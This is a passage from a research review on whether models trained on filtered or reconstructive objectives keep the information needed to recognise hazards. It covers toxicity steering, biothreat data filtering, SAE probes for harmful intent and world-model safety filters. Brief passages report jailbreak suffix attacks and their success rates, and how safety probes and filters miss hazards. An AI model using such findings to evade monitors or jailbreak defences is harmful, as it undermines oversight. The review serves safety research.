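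Relations were consistently linear above an average of about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (six billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. It did not matter when in training a relation reached the threshold. Some had passed it after only 41 billion tokens, and most of these already had a good linear map. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, as expected if capacity matters, but Merullo and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion about size from three models.

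A model can also recall a fact that it does not store in this form. Stars and their constellations co-occur only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data. Given five worked examples in the prompt, the model still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits succeeded. A model might similarly respond correctly to a rare hazard even when a linear method finds little sign of it in the model's representations.

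The study does not show that frequency causes linearity, because nobody retrained the models with altered counts, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. It also does not cover harm, and applying its thresholds to hazards or broken norms would be conjecture. Harm has no fixed pair of words to count, and a story can describe a poisoning without using the word "poison". Even for eight commonsense relations, such as a fruit and its outside colour, the correlation fell to 0.42. Merullo and colleagues suspect that co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often a text expresses that kind of relation. A linear map from subjects to objects also differs from a single direction that separates harmful text from harmless text.

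### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did vary the training data, and they chose a category more closely related to harm. They first trained a toy transformer with four dimensions on sequences from three cyclic Markov chains, each of which runs through the same four tokens in its own pattern. Each chain can produce four distinct sequences, so there were twelve features for four dimensions.

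Li and colleagues measured each feature's *entanglement*, the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. Entanglement is 0 when the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 when it is the same as another or exactly opposite to it. With twelve features in four dimensions, the average cannot go below 0.43. They made one chain rarer than the other two and trained ten models on each mixture. The rare chain's features were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards that of the other features, about 0.8, as the chain's share of the data grew.

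If toxicity is rare in filtered text, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated, more common concepts. Steering a model away from toxicity would then disturb those concepts too. To test this, the researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B on C4, a large collection of filtered web text, and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version with two random seeds.

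Li and colleagues probed the models with 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a set of human-rated benign and hateful statements about minority groups. For every attention head (a component that moves information between token positions), they trained a linear probe on its activations at the last token. They compared the model trained on C4 alone with the model whose data was 25% 4chan. Average accuracy across heads was only about 0.9 percentage points higher with 4chan (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The change was more visible in the upper tail, where more heads separated toxic from benign text well. Steering shifts the activations of only the 30 best heads, so these heads matter most for it.

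An automated rater then scored the toxicity of the models' completions from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The results for the clean model and for the model with 10% 4chan text were as follows, where a higher loss on ordinary web text means that steering did more damage to the model's general ability:

| Steering | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
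|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without steering, but less toxic at every steering strength. The same strength also raised its loss more, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still had a large advantage. Weak steering gave it a score of 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model's lowest score was 19.82, at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, most of the advantage disappeared with stronger steering. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gave 13.33 at 2.88.

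Above 10% 4chan text, adding more made the steered models more toxic again, although they remained less toxic than the steered clean model. ToxiGen scores followed a similar pattern after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers. The score was 38.86 with no 4chan text, 26.88 at 15% and 29.34 at 20%. The toy experiment doesn't explain the upturn, because more data only reduced entanglement there. The base model's toxicity may eventually grow faster than the ability to suppress it.

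Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated suffixes that push them to comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts with the clean model and on 38.5% with the 4chan model. The difference is 15 prompts and could well be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that the total training data grew with the toxic share, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Every model trained on all of the clean text, but the models with more 4chan text also had more training. Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts only on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where scores varied between 31.2% and 32.8%. They report no such check for the probes or the steering. Part of the gain could also come from 4chan's informal style or its frequent talk about the groups that ToxiGen covers. Adding the same number of tokens from a civil forum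 on similar subjects would test both explanations. The steering effect on ToxiGen is large enough that extra tokens are unlikely to account for all of it, but they could more easily account for the small gain in probe accuracy.

### Filtering out dangerous know-how

Developers, however, usually remove harmful text before pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes filters for not-safe-for-work content and personal data, and plans for filters that target individual harms. If a model needs to read toxic text to learn what toxicity is, this filtering could make it worse at recognizing toxicity. Experiments that removed technical knowledge had more encouraging results.

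O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of biological-threat terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models on harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on the filtered data did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no apparent decline.

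The filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But they could still understand and use that knowledge when the prompt supplied it. They did well on an open-book test of 1,000 questions, in which each prompt included a biology paper's abstract containing the answer.

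This seems to conflict with the toxicity results, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile them. Precise knowledge, such as which mutation has which effect, comes from a small subset of documents, so a filter can remove it. Toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests are tendencies that require no precise knowledge, and a model can pick them up from almost anywhere. For these tendencies, some exposure to bad examples may help a model learn what to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes filtering as apparently more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

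The distinction between technical knowledge and a tendency to behave badly is plausible, but it leaves out the ability to recognise that a text is toxic or that a procedure is dangerous. A person can know nothing about how to synthesise nerve agents and still know that they are deadly and that nobody should help make them. Whether a model can do the same after its training data is filtered depends on whether it can learn what counts as toxic or dangerous from the text that remains.

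### Recognising what the filter removed

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested recognition directly. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to acquire dangerous skills, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. They compared dropping whole documents with removing only individual medical tokens. At the largest size, a model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Dropping whole documents was equivalent to about 30 times less computation. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

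The filtered models still distinguished medical text from other text. Linear probes that classified tokens as medical or non-medical were only slightly less accurate on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller in larger models. Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

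Rathi and Radford think the probes and the refusals depend on unfamiliarity, since a model that has never trained on medical tokens can learn to refuse whatever looks new. To test this, they trained probes to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers, both of which the filter had targeted. The filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered one on this task, although they could still distinguish medical text from other text.

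Unfamiliarity does not help a model trained on filtered data detect toxicity, because toxic remarks mostly consist of ordinary words. "They are animals" is harmless in a text about a zoo and hateful in a text about refugees, and the model has seen every word in harmless contexts. Many technical hazards are probably similar. Work on making a virus spread more easily, for example, shares most of its vocabulary with vaccine research. If a filter removes only the dangerous documents, that vocabulary stays familiar, so unfamiliarity does not reveal the danger. Filtering out the whole vocabulary would cause a model that refuses unfamiliar text to refuse vaccine research too.

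Another approach is to keep information about harm but change how the text presents it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained one only on safe text. For the others, they at some point added examples of refusals and harmful passages that another model had rewritten to explain the danger. Some versions also had a written marker inserted at random positions in harmful passages. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely of all the base models (models that have not yet been instruction-tuned) to continue harmful prompts.

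A linear probe on the last layer separated safe from harmful text better when the new material was introduced earlier in training, especially if the material included the danger marker. This suggests that a model can learn to recognise harm without reading much harmful text in its original form. However, training a model to predict the marker teaches it from danger labels. The rewriting was also meant to preserve useful factual knowledge, so the experiment does not show that a model can still recognise harm when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

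### An experiment that would separate the two

To find out whether a model can recognise a hazard without knowing how to produce it, researchers would have to remove text that describes the hazard separately from text that explains how to produce it. For biological weapons, they could train one model on unfiltered text, a second on text without protocols and technical papers, and a third on text that also lacks news reports, histories, laws and safety guidance. They would replace whatever they removed with neutral text in a similar style, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens, unlike those in the 4chan experiment.

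Measuring know-how would require open-ended questions and a measure of how much further training restores the missing knowledge. Measuring recognition would require pairs of texts that share their vocabulary, such as a plan to make a virus more contagious and a plan for a vaccine against it. The probe should be trained on some pathogens and tested on others. It should also separate the pairs better than a simple measure of how unlikely each text is under the model. Otherwise, the probe may only be detecting that the dangerous text is unfamiliar to the model. Refusal training on the same pairs would then show whether the model can act on the distinction.

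If the model that never saw the protocols failed the know-how questions but matched the unfiltered model on the pairs, recognition would not require know-how. If it failed both, at least some recognition would depend on technical detail. The result could well differ between hazards, because news reports describe poisonings and explosions at length, but the difference between a safe and an unsafe change to a virus may appear only in the papers that a filter removes.

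Part of this is already possible because O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models. If a probe separated the pairs equally well in both, that would be good evidence that recognition doesn't require the know-how. A failure would be harder to interpret because the blocklist selected documents by their vocabulary. It probably removed warnings and news reports along with the technical papers, so it would be unclear which removal caused the failure.

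## What reconstruction keeps and what it discards

Reconstruction objectives usually minimize squared error, so a small code tends to keep the parts of the input that vary most. It may therefore discard a hazard that varies very little.

### Why squared error favours variance

Suppose every image consists of two independent quantities: its overall brightness B, with a variance of 100, and a hazard mark H, with a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and both means here are zero. The code holds one number, z = r₁B + r₂H, where r₁² + r₂² = 1, and the decoder rebuilds the image by multiplying z by the same two weights. The average loss is

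loss = 101 − (100r₁² + r₂²)

where 101 is the total variance and the bracket is the variance of z. A code that keeps only brightness has a loss of 1, and a code that keeps only the mark has a loss of 100. Weighting them equally gives 50.5. The best linear code is therefore brightness alone. Since brightness and the mark are independent, this code carries 0 bits about the mark, and a classifier built on it can only guess.

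A nonlinear encoder could interleave the digits of B and H in a single number, but even slight noise would corrupt the code, and training is unlikely to find it. A code with two numbers would keep both quantities. In general, the best linear code with k numbers keeps the k directions in which the inputs vary most, as in principal component analysis (PCA). In a real image, the mark is one of thousands of directions of variation, of which the code keeps only k.

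The ranking depends on units. Dividing brightness by 20 cuts its variance to 0.25, and the best one-number code then keeps the mark, even though the danger hasn't changed. In a photograph, all pixels share a unit, so a hazard's variance depends on how many pixels it covers, how strongly it contrasts with its surroundings and how often it appears.

Reconstruction can discard a large mark if it is rare. A mark of size s that appears in a fraction p of images has a variance of s²p(1 − p). If its size is 10, as large as a typical swing in brightness, and it appears in 0.1% of images, its variance is about 0.1. A code without the mark has a squared error of almost 100 on the images that contain it, but this adds only about 0.1 to the average over all images. A mark this rare would need a size of about 316 to displace brightness from the code.

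### Do the discarded directions matter?

The example assumes that the important quantity has low variance, which need not be true of real images. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested this on photographs of objects. They ranked the directions in a dataset called TinyImageNet by variance, removed some of them from every image, and trained a network to classify what remained. With the top directions, which accounted for 90% of the variance, the network classified 45% of test images correctly. With the bottom directions, which accounted for only 20%, it reached 55%. (The two sets overlap, which is why the shares add up to more than 100%.)

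The effect was weak or absent for images without backgrounds. It grew with cluttered backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution, so reconstructive training probably handles a small hazard in a busy scene poorly.

Balestriero and LeCun also found that deep autoencoders learned to reconstruct the high-variance directions first and the rest exponentially more slowly. In the simplest linear case, learning time is roughly inversely proportional to variance. The common hazard mark would then take about 100 times as many training steps as brightness, and the rare one about 1,000 times as many, even if the code had room for every direction.

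In a third experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in whether the code also had to support a classifier. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy on a ten-class task ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the code has kept the information a safety classifier needs. Adding labels did not make the reconstructions worse, so a developer who has hazard labels could train with them too, provided the code is large enough for both reconstruction and classification.

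Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) dispute the interpretation in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*. They divided images into bands of directions and trained a separate network on each band. The highest-variance band was usually the most useful, but almost any band worked surprisingly well, including bands chosen at random. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, a network trained on a band of fine detail in which people could not recognise anything still reached 65% accuracy. The weakest result was 20% accuracy on the lowest-variance band of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%.

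According to Ramesh and colleagues, the two sets of results are compatible and appear to disagree because the papers define the top and bottom directions differently. Balestriero and LeCun defined them by share of variance. For CIFAR-10, Ramesh and colleagues count five directions that hold 90% of the variance and 3,067 that hold the rest, so a bottom set with a sizeable share of the variance has to include nearly every direction. Individually, high-variance directions are more useful to a classifier than low-variance ones.

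This redundancy helps with recognising objects from a compressed code. The outline, texture and colour of a dog all help to identify it, so a code can lose some of them and still be sufficient. Hazards may be less redundant. A hairline crack in a pipe, for example, may show in only a few pixels. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that redundancy may be a property of the tasks that animals and machines have chosen to do, and hazards are not chosen for being easy to see, so we can't assume they share it.

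They also trained a network on complete ImageNet images and then removed the coarse structure at test time. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance. The network had learned to use little of the fine detail, even though that detail was enough for a network trained on it alone.

Later work has complicated both positions. PCA describes linear autoencoders exactly, but *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling* (Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, 2026) cites a 2026 proof by Conde Mendes and colleagues that nonlinear ones can have an advantage over PCA. Variance alone therefore does not explain what deep networks learn. In the paper's own image experiments, further training of an ordinary autoencoder could lower its reconstruction error while a linear probe on its code got worse. Longer training evidently does not always help, although it should if useful low-variance features are learned last.

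### What masking changes

Medina Moreira and colleagues work out what difference it makes to score only hidden parts of the input, as masked prediction does, for an autoencoder whose code is a single number. Let r be the direction that the code keeps, with length 1, and let ρ be the fraction of the input that is hidden. Σ is the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each part of the input on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of parts elsewhere. The loss rewards a direction in proportion to

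full reconstruction: rᵀΣr

masked prediction: ρ(1 − ρ) rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r

Full reconstruction rewards capturing total variance, while masked prediction rewards capturing only the correlations between different parts of the input. The diagonal terms drop out of that reward because no part is ever both visible and hidden, so none can help predict itself. The factor ρ(1 − ρ) is the chance that one given part is visible and another is hidden. The full masked loss also penalizes reliance on noisy inputs.

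In this example, the image has three regions. A flickering lamp lights only region 1, with a variance of 100, and is unrelated to anything else. The hazard mark has a variance of 1 and appears with the same value in regions 2 and 3. Half of the image is hidden on average, so ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.25. The last row of the table covers different images, in which the mark appears only in region 2.

| What the code keeps | Reward under full reconstruction | Reward under masked prediction |
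|---|---|---|
| Flicker in region 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Mark shared by regions 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Mark in region 2 only | 1 | 0 |

Full reconstruction keeps the flicker, but masked prediction doesn't reward keeping it, however bright it is. Masked prediction keeps the shared mark because seeing the mark in one region helps to predict the other.

Masked prediction does not reward a model for encoding a mark that is confined to one region of an image and independent of the rest. No predictor, linear or not, can use the mark to fill in other regions or infer it from them. This holds however large or common the mark is, and however much room the code has. Full reconstruction would keep the mark if the code had enough room. If a crack in a pipe comes with a puddle below it, masked prediction rewards encoding the connection, but it gives no reward for encoding a dry crack that looks like any other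 scratch. Next-token training likewise gives no reward for encoding a hazard that leaves no trace in later text.

Masking also does not suppress a nuisance common to the whole image. If the flicker were a change in overall brightness, with the same variance of 100 in all three regions, masked prediction would give it a reward of 50, compared with 0.25 for the mark.

Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that linear masked prediction can outperform PCA on data with one shared feature and independent noise that is stronger in some input coordinates than in others. Masked prediction recovers the feature at least partly once the number of training examples exceeds a fixed multiple of the number of coordinates. Under suitable conditions on the noise, PCA recovers none of it, however large the multiple. They predict no advantage for masking when the noise is equally strong in every coordinate.

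They also estimate how much data a weak feature requires, using a method from statistical physics that is not a rigorous proof. The number of examples per coordinate has to exceed about

(κ₂/β²) · [1 + (1/K)(1/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) − 1)]

where β is the strength of the feature, κ₂ grows as the noise becomes more uneven, and K is the number of different masks applied to each example. With half the input hidden, a single fixed mask per example requires twice as many examples as fresh masks every time. With 15% hidden, it requires almost four times as many. A small trial on a version of BERT pointed the same way: the average score on eight language tasks was 62.7 with one mask per text, 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with fresh masks.

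Feature strength matters more for hazards. A shared mark that is a tenth as common has about a tenth of the variance, so this formula implies it would need about 100 times as many examples. This is an extrapolation, because none of the experiments involved rare features or hazards.

Other ways of corrupting the input do not necessarily help. In the linear setting, Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding Gaussian noise to the input makes no difference to later classification, because the noise is equally strong in every direction and leaves the ranking of directions unchanged. They found that masking helped on some datasets and hurt on others, depending on the size of the hidden patches, so a developer who does not know which hazards matter has little basis for choosing how to mask.

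### Sparse autoencoders

Reconstruction also serves as a tool for inspecting models that have already finished training. Because of superposition, a language model's individual activations are hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to rebuild the language model's activation vector x from a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero. In the notation of *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), with a common form of the sparsity penalty added,

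f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The numbers in f are called latents, and σ sets many of them to zero. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, such as "chemistry" or "a request for instructions". According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the squared error in the loss keeps the encoder from producing tidy labels that have little to do with the activations, and the penalty keeps it from using many small latents on every input. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest latents.

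The variance argument carries over with one change. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length s to the activations on a fraction p of tokens, in a direction that no other concept uses, and a latent can supply that direction at unit length. The latent's best value on those tokens is s − λ/2, slightly less than the true size, and having the latent lowers the average loss by

p(s − λ/2)²

With s = 2 and λ = 1, representing a concept that appears on 1% of tokens reduces the average loss by 0.0225. For a concept that appears on one token in 100,000, the reduction is a thousandth as large. If the number of latents is limited, the more common concept gets the latent. A concept with s below λ/2 gets no latent, even if the language model relies on it.

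*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that, without additional assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always appear together. If every request for a poison recipe in the SAE's training data also used crude language, one latent could cover both. That latent would then respond incorrectly to a polite request for a poison recipe.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

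The most relevant test of what SAEs lose comes from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, they tried to detect harmful user requests from the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2, an open chat model with nine billion parameters. They compared ordinary linear probes on the activations with probes that could use only SAE latents.

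The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, wording meant to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Other prompts set an innocent task involving harmful text, such as counting its words. Another 3,850 prompts came from different collections and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks absent from training. The team expected SAE probes to do better on these new prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

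The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. No single latent matched it, even on the training prompts. Probes that combined up to about twenty latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones.

In a separate test, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x. This lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. If the 0.048 drop is in AUROC, like the other scores, the reconstruction probe scored about 0.95 on the new prompts. It would then rank a harmful prompt below a harmless one in about one in twenty pairs, compared with one in a thousand for the probe trained on the original activations.

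The team considered several explanations for the poor results. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly, or it may lack some of the necessary directions. The reconstruction test suggests that missing directions are at least part of the answer, because a probe on x̂ can draw on all the latents together. It doesn't need harmful intent to be simple or any latent to be clean, but it cannot use the part of x that the SAE failed to rebuild. The drop on familiar prompts was very small, so a developer who tested only on prompts like those used in training could easily overlook such a loss.

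Some of this loss may occur because the original SAEs were trained on ordinary text, which contains few harmful requests to chatbots. After further training on real chat conversations, the latents closed about half of the gap to the ordinary probe, and the drop from using reconstructions shrank from 0.048 to 0.039. But also adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data, sometimes repeatedly, didn't change performance significantly. The team warns that its measurements were noisy, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, adding the prompts should have helped more if a shortage of harmful requests in the training data were the only problem.

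The comparison favoured the ordinary probe in one respect, because the team had first used SAE latents to clean the data. One of the best latents responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. Without this cleaning, the ordinary probe would presumably have learned the same shortcut. The near-perfect score also comes from a chat model, which has had training beyond next-token prediction, so it is not evidence about what prediction alone preserves.

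### Scarce examples and the case for the defence

Even if SAEs lose some information, they might still help when a concept has few labelled examples, since a probe on a handful of latents has less to learn. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simple baselines over many datasets and under difficult conditions. By Smith and colleagues' account, the SAE probes beat the baselines only rarely, when many labels were wrong or perhaps when there was little data. They did better on simple concepts with one closely matching latent than on subtle ones. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers warn that an SAE's reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to its usefulness, which echoes the finding about image autoencoders.

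These experiments concern concepts with few labels. A concept can also be rare in the SAE's training text, in which case the SAE may have no latent for it. Unusual hazards are likely to have both problems.

Sam Marks, a researcher who had used SAEs to remove gender bias from a classifier, replied to the DeepMind team that probing was the wrong test. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into meaningful concepts, with nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. The experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect this. The team answered that they would have accepted a slightly worse score, but that a large gap suggests the SAE had not captured the right concepts.

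Marks's objection is convincing for the probes on a few latents, but it does not cover the reconstruction test, where the probe could use everything the SAE had kept. He agrees that poor reconstruction legitimately counts against SAEs. Another commenter suggested that the SAE may have found a concept the model really uses, close to harmful intent but not identical to the labels' human definition of it. That could explain why no single latent matched the labels, but not why the full reconstruction lost information that the original activations contained.

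Defenders also point to tasks that lack suitable labels. Marks gives the example of removing gender's influence from a classifier that predicts occupation, without any data that separates gender from occupation. He concedes that simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on that task. *Position* (2025) recommends using SAEs mainly to discover unknowns. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out such uses, but in their tests, simple methods matched SAEs at finding accidental patterns and low-quality data.

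DeepMind's team has since moved further towards methods it can check on concrete safety tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on a model's awareness of being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

The best argument for SAEs is still that they can reveal hazards nobody has thought to label, which an ordinary probe cannot do. But such hazards are probably rare, and the reconstruction loss rewards rare features least. Researchers could test this by varying how often known hazards appear in the SAE's training text, then probing the reconstruction error x − x̂ for each one. If probes detect the rare hazards there more easily than the common ones, an SAE is likely to miss unknown hazards of the same kind.

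## World models that predict their own future states can lose hazards

Unlike reconstruction, latent prediction lets an encoder leave a feature of the input out of both the code and the target without raising the error. In a robot's world model, that feature may be what makes a movement dangerous.

### A deviation that grows unseen

To prove that latent prediction can lose every unstable direction, Toso and colleagues construct an encoder that does so. Two coordinates are enough to show how it works. Let u and s measure how far a robot is from its intended state, and let the action a push both:

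uₜ₊₁ = 1.2uₜ + aₜ

sₜ₊₁ = 0.5sₜ + aₜ

Without correction, u grows by a fifth and s halves at every step. Suppose the encoder ignores u and outputs z = s/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of s. The next code is then 0.5z + a/σ, and a predictor that uses this formula never makes an error. If s is normally distributed in the training data, z follows the standard normal distribution, which is the target of SIGReg, the penalty against collapse. The prediction loss and the SIGReg penalty are then both at their minimum.

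If u starts at 0.01 instead of 0, it reaches 0.01 × 1.2⁴⁰, or about 15, after 40 steps without correction. The codes are the same as if u had started at 0.

A controller that receives only the codes can't prevent this. Consider two runs that start with the same s, one with u = 0 and the other with u = 0.01. Their first codes match, so the controller chooses the same action in both, which makes the next codes match too, and so on. The actions affect u equally in both runs, so the difference in u is 0.01 × 1.2ᵗ after t steps whatever the controller does. The controller can therefore bring u back to zero in at most one of the runs. Remembering earlier codes doesn't help, because those match too.

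Toso and colleagues study linear systems whose actions can correct every unstable direction. They prove that a controller can stabilise such a system from the encoder's codes if and only if every direction that does not shrink by itself eventually affects those codes, either directly or through its influence on something the encoder keeps.

The proof shows that the loss permits an encoder to drop u, not that training must produce such an encoder. An encoder that kept u instead of s would also allow perfect prediction, and it would meet SIGReg's target if u followed a bell curve. Both encoders would then have the same loss, so the outcome depends on the data and the course of training.

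Toso and colleagues simulated a system with a growth factor of 1.25 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, and used a code consisting of a single number. They varied the starting values 30 times as much in the shrinking direction as in the growing one, because a robot that avoids accidents rarely strays far in the directions that lead to them. Training with prediction and SIGReg produced a code poorly aligned with the growing direction, and the controller built on it failed.

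The same happened in a linear approximation of CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, although the code had three numbers to represent four state variables. When the researchers replaced the factor of 1.25 with 0.25, both directions decayed on their own, and losing one did no harm.

### Reconstructing the actions

Toso and colleagues propose adding a decoder that receives the codes at the start and end of a window of H steps and has to reconstruct the actions in between:

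loss = (1/H) Σₜ ‖âₜ − aₜ‖²

Here âₜ is the decoder's estimate of the robot's action aₜ. The decoder can recover the action only if the code contains information about the action's effects.

In the example with u and s, a window of one step is not enough. The difference sₜ₊₁ − 0.5sₜ equals the action, so a code without u still allows perfect reconstruction. Over two steps, however, the same code provides only one equation for two unknown actions:

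s₂ − 0.25s₀ = 0.5a₀ + a₁

The action sequences (0, 1) and (2, 0) have the same effect on s, so the decoder can't tell them apart. A code that also holds u provides a second equation,

u₂ − 1.44u₀ = 1.2a₀ + a₁

and the two together determine both actions. Exact reconstruction over two steps therefore requires the code to keep u.

The general theorem covers linear systems with a linear decoder. If the training actions vary freely and the reconstruction is exact, the encoder preserves every direction that the actions can change within H steps.

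Toso and colleagues also argue that growing directions should be the easiest to identify, because the effects of actions build up in them. In the example, ten independent random pushes, each with a variance of 1, give u a variance of about 85 and s a variance of 1.3. The advantage would be much smaller with the three-step window they used for their image-based models, which would give variances of 4.5 and 1.3.

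The theorem doesn't cover those models because the simulated robots are nonlinear and training reduces the reconstruction error without eliminating it. Even in the linear approximation, CartPole has four state variables and one force, so actions take at least four steps to reach its unstable direction.

On CartPole, the researchers derived a simple feedback rule from each learned model and ran it for ten trials of 300 steps. The rule kept the pole balanced in every trial when the model was trained with action reconstruction, but in none when it was trained with prediction and SIGReg.

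But the SIGReg models evidently still held some information about the falling pole, in a form that the simple rule couldn't use. Two other planners, which search over whole sequences of actions and replan repeatedly, succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials with the same models. The simple rule also succeeded in 40% of trials with one SIGReg model when its predictor received the last five actions instead of only the latest.

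The results on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, are better evidence that something was missing. All the models used a planner that searches over action sequences. With action reconstruction, the robot moved forward 9.15 metres on average, compared with 0.06 and 0.66 metres for two SIGReg models and 14.43 metres for a planner that used the simulator. However, the planner depends on both the encoder and the predictor, so the fault could lie in the predictor.

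In PointMaze, where a ball rolls through a maze to a goal and has no unstable direction, the choice of loss made little difference. The sampling planner reached the goal in 90% of trials with SIGReg and in 90% to 100% with action reconstruction. Each success rate comes from ten trials, and the researchers list a single random seed for training, so small differences are weak evidence.

### An obstacle that the actions do not move

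Mootz and colleagues tested a world model in a version of PointMaze with an extra orange block, placed at random in one of seven free cells. The encoder received two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images showed the block. The model lost information about the block even though it already included action reconstruction.

Each action consists of five pushes on the ball. An action is a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block, either during the pushes or while it brakes afterwards. In 3,000 episodes of random actions, about 17% of actions were hazards.

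A latent safety filter computes a danger score from the code and the proposed action. If the score reaches a threshold, the filter blocks the action and the ball brakes instead. Mootz and colleagues set the threshold by *conformal calibration* on known hazards. They took one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes, ranked the scores and used the 11th lowest as the threshold. If a new hazard comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 11/599, or 1.8%, just under the 2% target.

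This guarantee holds for any encoder, even one that discards every image. A worse code usually leads to more refusals of safe actions, because the threshold must be low enough to catch hazards that look safe.

To measure how much caution a code requires, Mootz and colleagues group similar codes and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose 600 safe actions are in a cell without hazards, 300 share a cell with five hazards, and 100 share a cell with 95. The overlap is 40%. If a filter gives one verdict per cell, it must refuse both mixed cells to block every hazard, so it also refuses 40% of the safe actions.

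The overlap depends on cell size. A trained classifier can also make distinctions within a cell, so it can refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. The measure is useful mainly for comparing codes at the same resolution.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs. In one, they trained the world model without safety labels and put a classifier on its code. In another, they added a loss for predicting the labels to the world model's own training. The remaining design left the world model alone and gave the filter a separate encoder trained only on labels. They tested each on ordinary actions and on 600 pairs of scenes in which moving the block changes the correct verdict:

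| | World model's code | World model also trained on labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs that fall into one cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs with both verdicts correct | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
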